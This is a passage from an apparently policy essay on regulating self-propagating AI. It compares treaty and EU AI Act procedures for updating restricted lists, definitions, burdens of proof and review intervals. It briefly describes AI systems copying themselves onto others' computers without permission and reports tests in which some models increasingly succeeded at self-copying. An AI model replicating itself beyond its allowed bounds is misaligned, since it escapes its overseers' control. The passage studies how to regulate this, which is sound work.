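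The opponents had an advantage because each expert group was temporary. The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments could end the monitoring by refusing to renew it. If the parties had made the group permanent in 2022, the same few governments would have needed everyone else's agreement to abolish it. *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a small minority had similarly blocked work on further guidance for assessing the risks of living modified organisms.

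The parties adopted a decision on synthetic biology at their seventeenth conference, COP 17, which ended in Yerevan on October 31, 2026. The closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists synthetic biology among the subjects decided but does not mention the expert group or the horizon scanning, so it does not show whether the group's supporters or opponents prevailed.

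Either result would mean a long wait. Under the August draft, the parties would consider a new group's findings at their next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. The draft also asked for a review of all the treaty's work on synthetic biology since 2010, including gaps and duplication. Delegates had not bracketed that request, but the review would only have to be finished before COP 19, in 2030 if the parties keep meeting every two years.

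The process also could not change what the law covered. The experts could report that a new kind of organism fell outside the Cartagena Protocol's definition, but only the parties could change that definition, by amending the Protocol. An AI law can avoid this by requiring the regulator to respond to the monitoring body's reports. If the body reports that a kind of system can spread but falls outside the restricted class, the regulator might have 60 days to propose changing the definition or publish its reasons for refusing.

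### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two ways to adjust the class of models with systemic risk without new legislation.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also take the power away. This keeps elected politicians involved without requiring them to negotiate every change.

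It can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the factors to consider, including the model's size, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons.

The threshold is still the one legislators chose in 2024, and the Commission is not known to have designated any model below it. The procedure looks fast as written, but it is not yet clear how the Commission would handle a disputed case.

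The Commission set another boundary less formally, in guidelines published in July 2025. It said it would generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it could produce language, or make images or video from text. The Commission can issue and revise guidelines quickly, but they do not bind the courts, so a company that follows them could still lose a case.

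Neither power would fully solve the problem of a small model that copies itself well. The Commission can designate a model only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Qwen3.6-27B is good at one dangerous task but is not among the most advanced models overall. Changing the compute threshold would also help little, because the threshold measures compute rather than the ability to self-copy.

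Only ordinary legislation can change the Act's list of prohibited practices, which includes some kinds of social scoring, although the Commission must consider every year whether the list needs amending. This division of powers is sensible for self-propagating AI too. A regulator could decide that another model needs testing and containment, but only the legislature could make a new kind of conduct a crime.

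### Adding nerve agents to the chemical weapons lists

On March 4, 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. Novichoks were not then on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection.

The treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes to these lists, which takes about a year when a change is undisputed. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no government objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the treaty's members are notified.

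| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 16, 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals |
| January 14, 2019 | The Executive Council recommended the proposal |
| Spring 2019 | Russia, whose own proposal had not won the council's support, objected |
| November 27, 2019 | All the treaty's members adopted both proposals, in revised form, at their annual conference |
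| June 7, 2020 | The changes took effect |

This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997. It took almost 20 months from the first proposal and 27 from the attack. Russia's objection delayed the change by several months but could not block it, because an objection sends a proposal to the full conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if members cannot reach consensus. Under the biodiversity treaty, by contrast, an objection can block a change.

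The delay in listing Novichoks did less harm than it might have, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion already banned their use as weapons. Listing them mainly added duties to declare the chemicals and accept inspections. A list of restricted AI systems needs a similar general rule to cover systems not yet listed.

### Whether negotiators need a definition first

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

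For much of that time, they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. British military doctrine from 2011 counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent". China's 2018 proposal described weapons that act without human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what people expect.

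The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It does not meet the British definition, because it does not understand anybody's intentions, or the Chinese one, because it does not learn. A government could support a ban that used China's definition without giving up any weapon it had or was likely to want.

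These definitions partly reflected what each government was willing to restrict, so more work on the wording would not have removed the disagreement. Similarly, a better definition of gene drives would not have settled whether anyone should release them. The definition also cannot explain all 13 years, since the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and this treaty's members also decide by consensus.

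The talks continued with a working description. A draft the chair circulated in 2025 described these weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening in those tasks. The description is close to the American definition and broad enough to include the Harpy. Negotiators could use it to discuss what human control should mean without first agreeing on which weapons to ban.

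Negotiators on self-propagating AI could probably do the same. They could start with "systems that can get copies running on other people's computers without permission" and work out duties to test, contain and report. Some of those decisions would help them settle the definition. If they restricted only publication and uncontained use, for example, the class could be fairly broad, because nobody would lose the right to do research.

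A working description can also stay in use after it has served its purpose. The biodiversity treaty's provisional footnote on geoengineering dates from 2010, and its parties have never replaced it. Negotiators of AI rules could set a deadline for either adopting a definition or naming who will write one. In any case, they need an exact definition before anyone faces a penalty under the rules.

### Burden of proof and appeals

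Under the AI Act, who bears the burden of proof depends on how much compute was used to train the model. If it was more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer must give well-supported reasons why the model does not pose a systemic risk. Below that threshold, the Commission must make the case for designating the model as a systemic risk.

Such presumptions are awkward in criminal law, because a prosecutor normally has to prove every part of an offence. A legislature could address this by having the regulator notify a developer in writing that its model is covered, and making it a crime to publish the weights after receiving the notice. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the developer received the notice and then published the weights, but not the model's true success rate. This is fair only if the developer had a real chance to challenge the notice first.

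A restriction on releasing model weights should, by default, stay in force while the developer appeals. General European Union law already takes this approach. A company has two months to challenge a Commission decision in court, and the decision applies unless the court suspends it. A developer that was wrongly restricted loses some months of sales or influence, but weights published during an appeal can't be recovered, even if the court upholds the restriction.

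A delay of a few months can still ruin a small company, so the law should also set a deadline for the appeal, perhaps 60 days. In the meantime, the law could let the developer offer access to the model through its own computers, provided that the developer monitors the model and can switch it off.

For the same reason, the regulator should be able to add a model to the class faster than it can remove one. American drug law offers a way to keep quick additions from becoming permanent just because no one reviews them. The government can place a new drug in the most restricted category after 30 days' notice, but the order expires after two years, or three with an extension, unless the government confirms it through the ordinary procedure.

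### How often to review the numbers

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continues, the amount needed falls by this factor after *m* months:

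2^(*m*/8)

The formula shows how far a threshold would slip while each kind of procedure ran its course:

| Procedure | Months | Computing needed for the same performance falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Objection period for an EU delegated act | 3 to 6 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Undisputed change to the chemical weapons lists | 12 | 2.8 |
| Novichok additions, from first proposal to effect | 20 | 5.7 |
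| One biodiversity conference to the next | 24 | 8 |
| New EU plant rules, from proposal to entry into force | 36 | 23 |

After 24 months, a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations using only about 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. This estimate is for general performance, and the ability to self-copy may improve faster or slower. In Palisade Research's tests, Anthropic's Opus models went from rarely to usually succeeding at self-copying within nine months, so a yearly review could have missed the whole change.

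A review every six months would suit the numbers and test targets better. The legislature could review the restricted acts and penalties every three or four years, since these depend less on the state of the technology. It also has to say what happens if nobody completes a review. The old rule should stay in force until somebody replaces it, because a restriction that lapses gives its opponents a reason to delay, as the biodiversity treaty's temporary expert groups did. Emergency additions, however, should lapse if nobody completes a review, because a hasty decision could otherwise last too long.

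### Experts who work for the regulated companies

The people who know most about a new technology often work for its developers. Gene drive researchers wrote the 2020 definition that the biodiversity treaty's experts partly adapted for their 2024 guidance. Critics had already complained that developers were choosing the terms, though the researchers' authorship does not make the definition a bad one.

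The biodiversity treaty has conflict-of-interest rules for members of its expert groups. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) asks the parties to extend them to consultants. This gap matters because a consultant without a vote can still influence which options the experts consider by writing the background study. The AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers.

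Disclosing conflicts of interest does not solve the problem if nearly every qualified person has worked for a developer, owns shares in one or hopes to be hired by one. A regulator can pay for its own testing staff, recruit from universities and computer security firms, and bar its experts from taking jobs with regulated companies for a year or two after they leave. These measures cost money, and strict rules may drive away the experts the regulator most needs.

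Companies should be able to submit evidence and comment publicly on drafts, because they may notice faults that officials miss. Security professionals found such faults in the 2013 controls on intrusion software. But people with a financial interest in the result should not vote on the pass mark or decide whether a particular model meets it.
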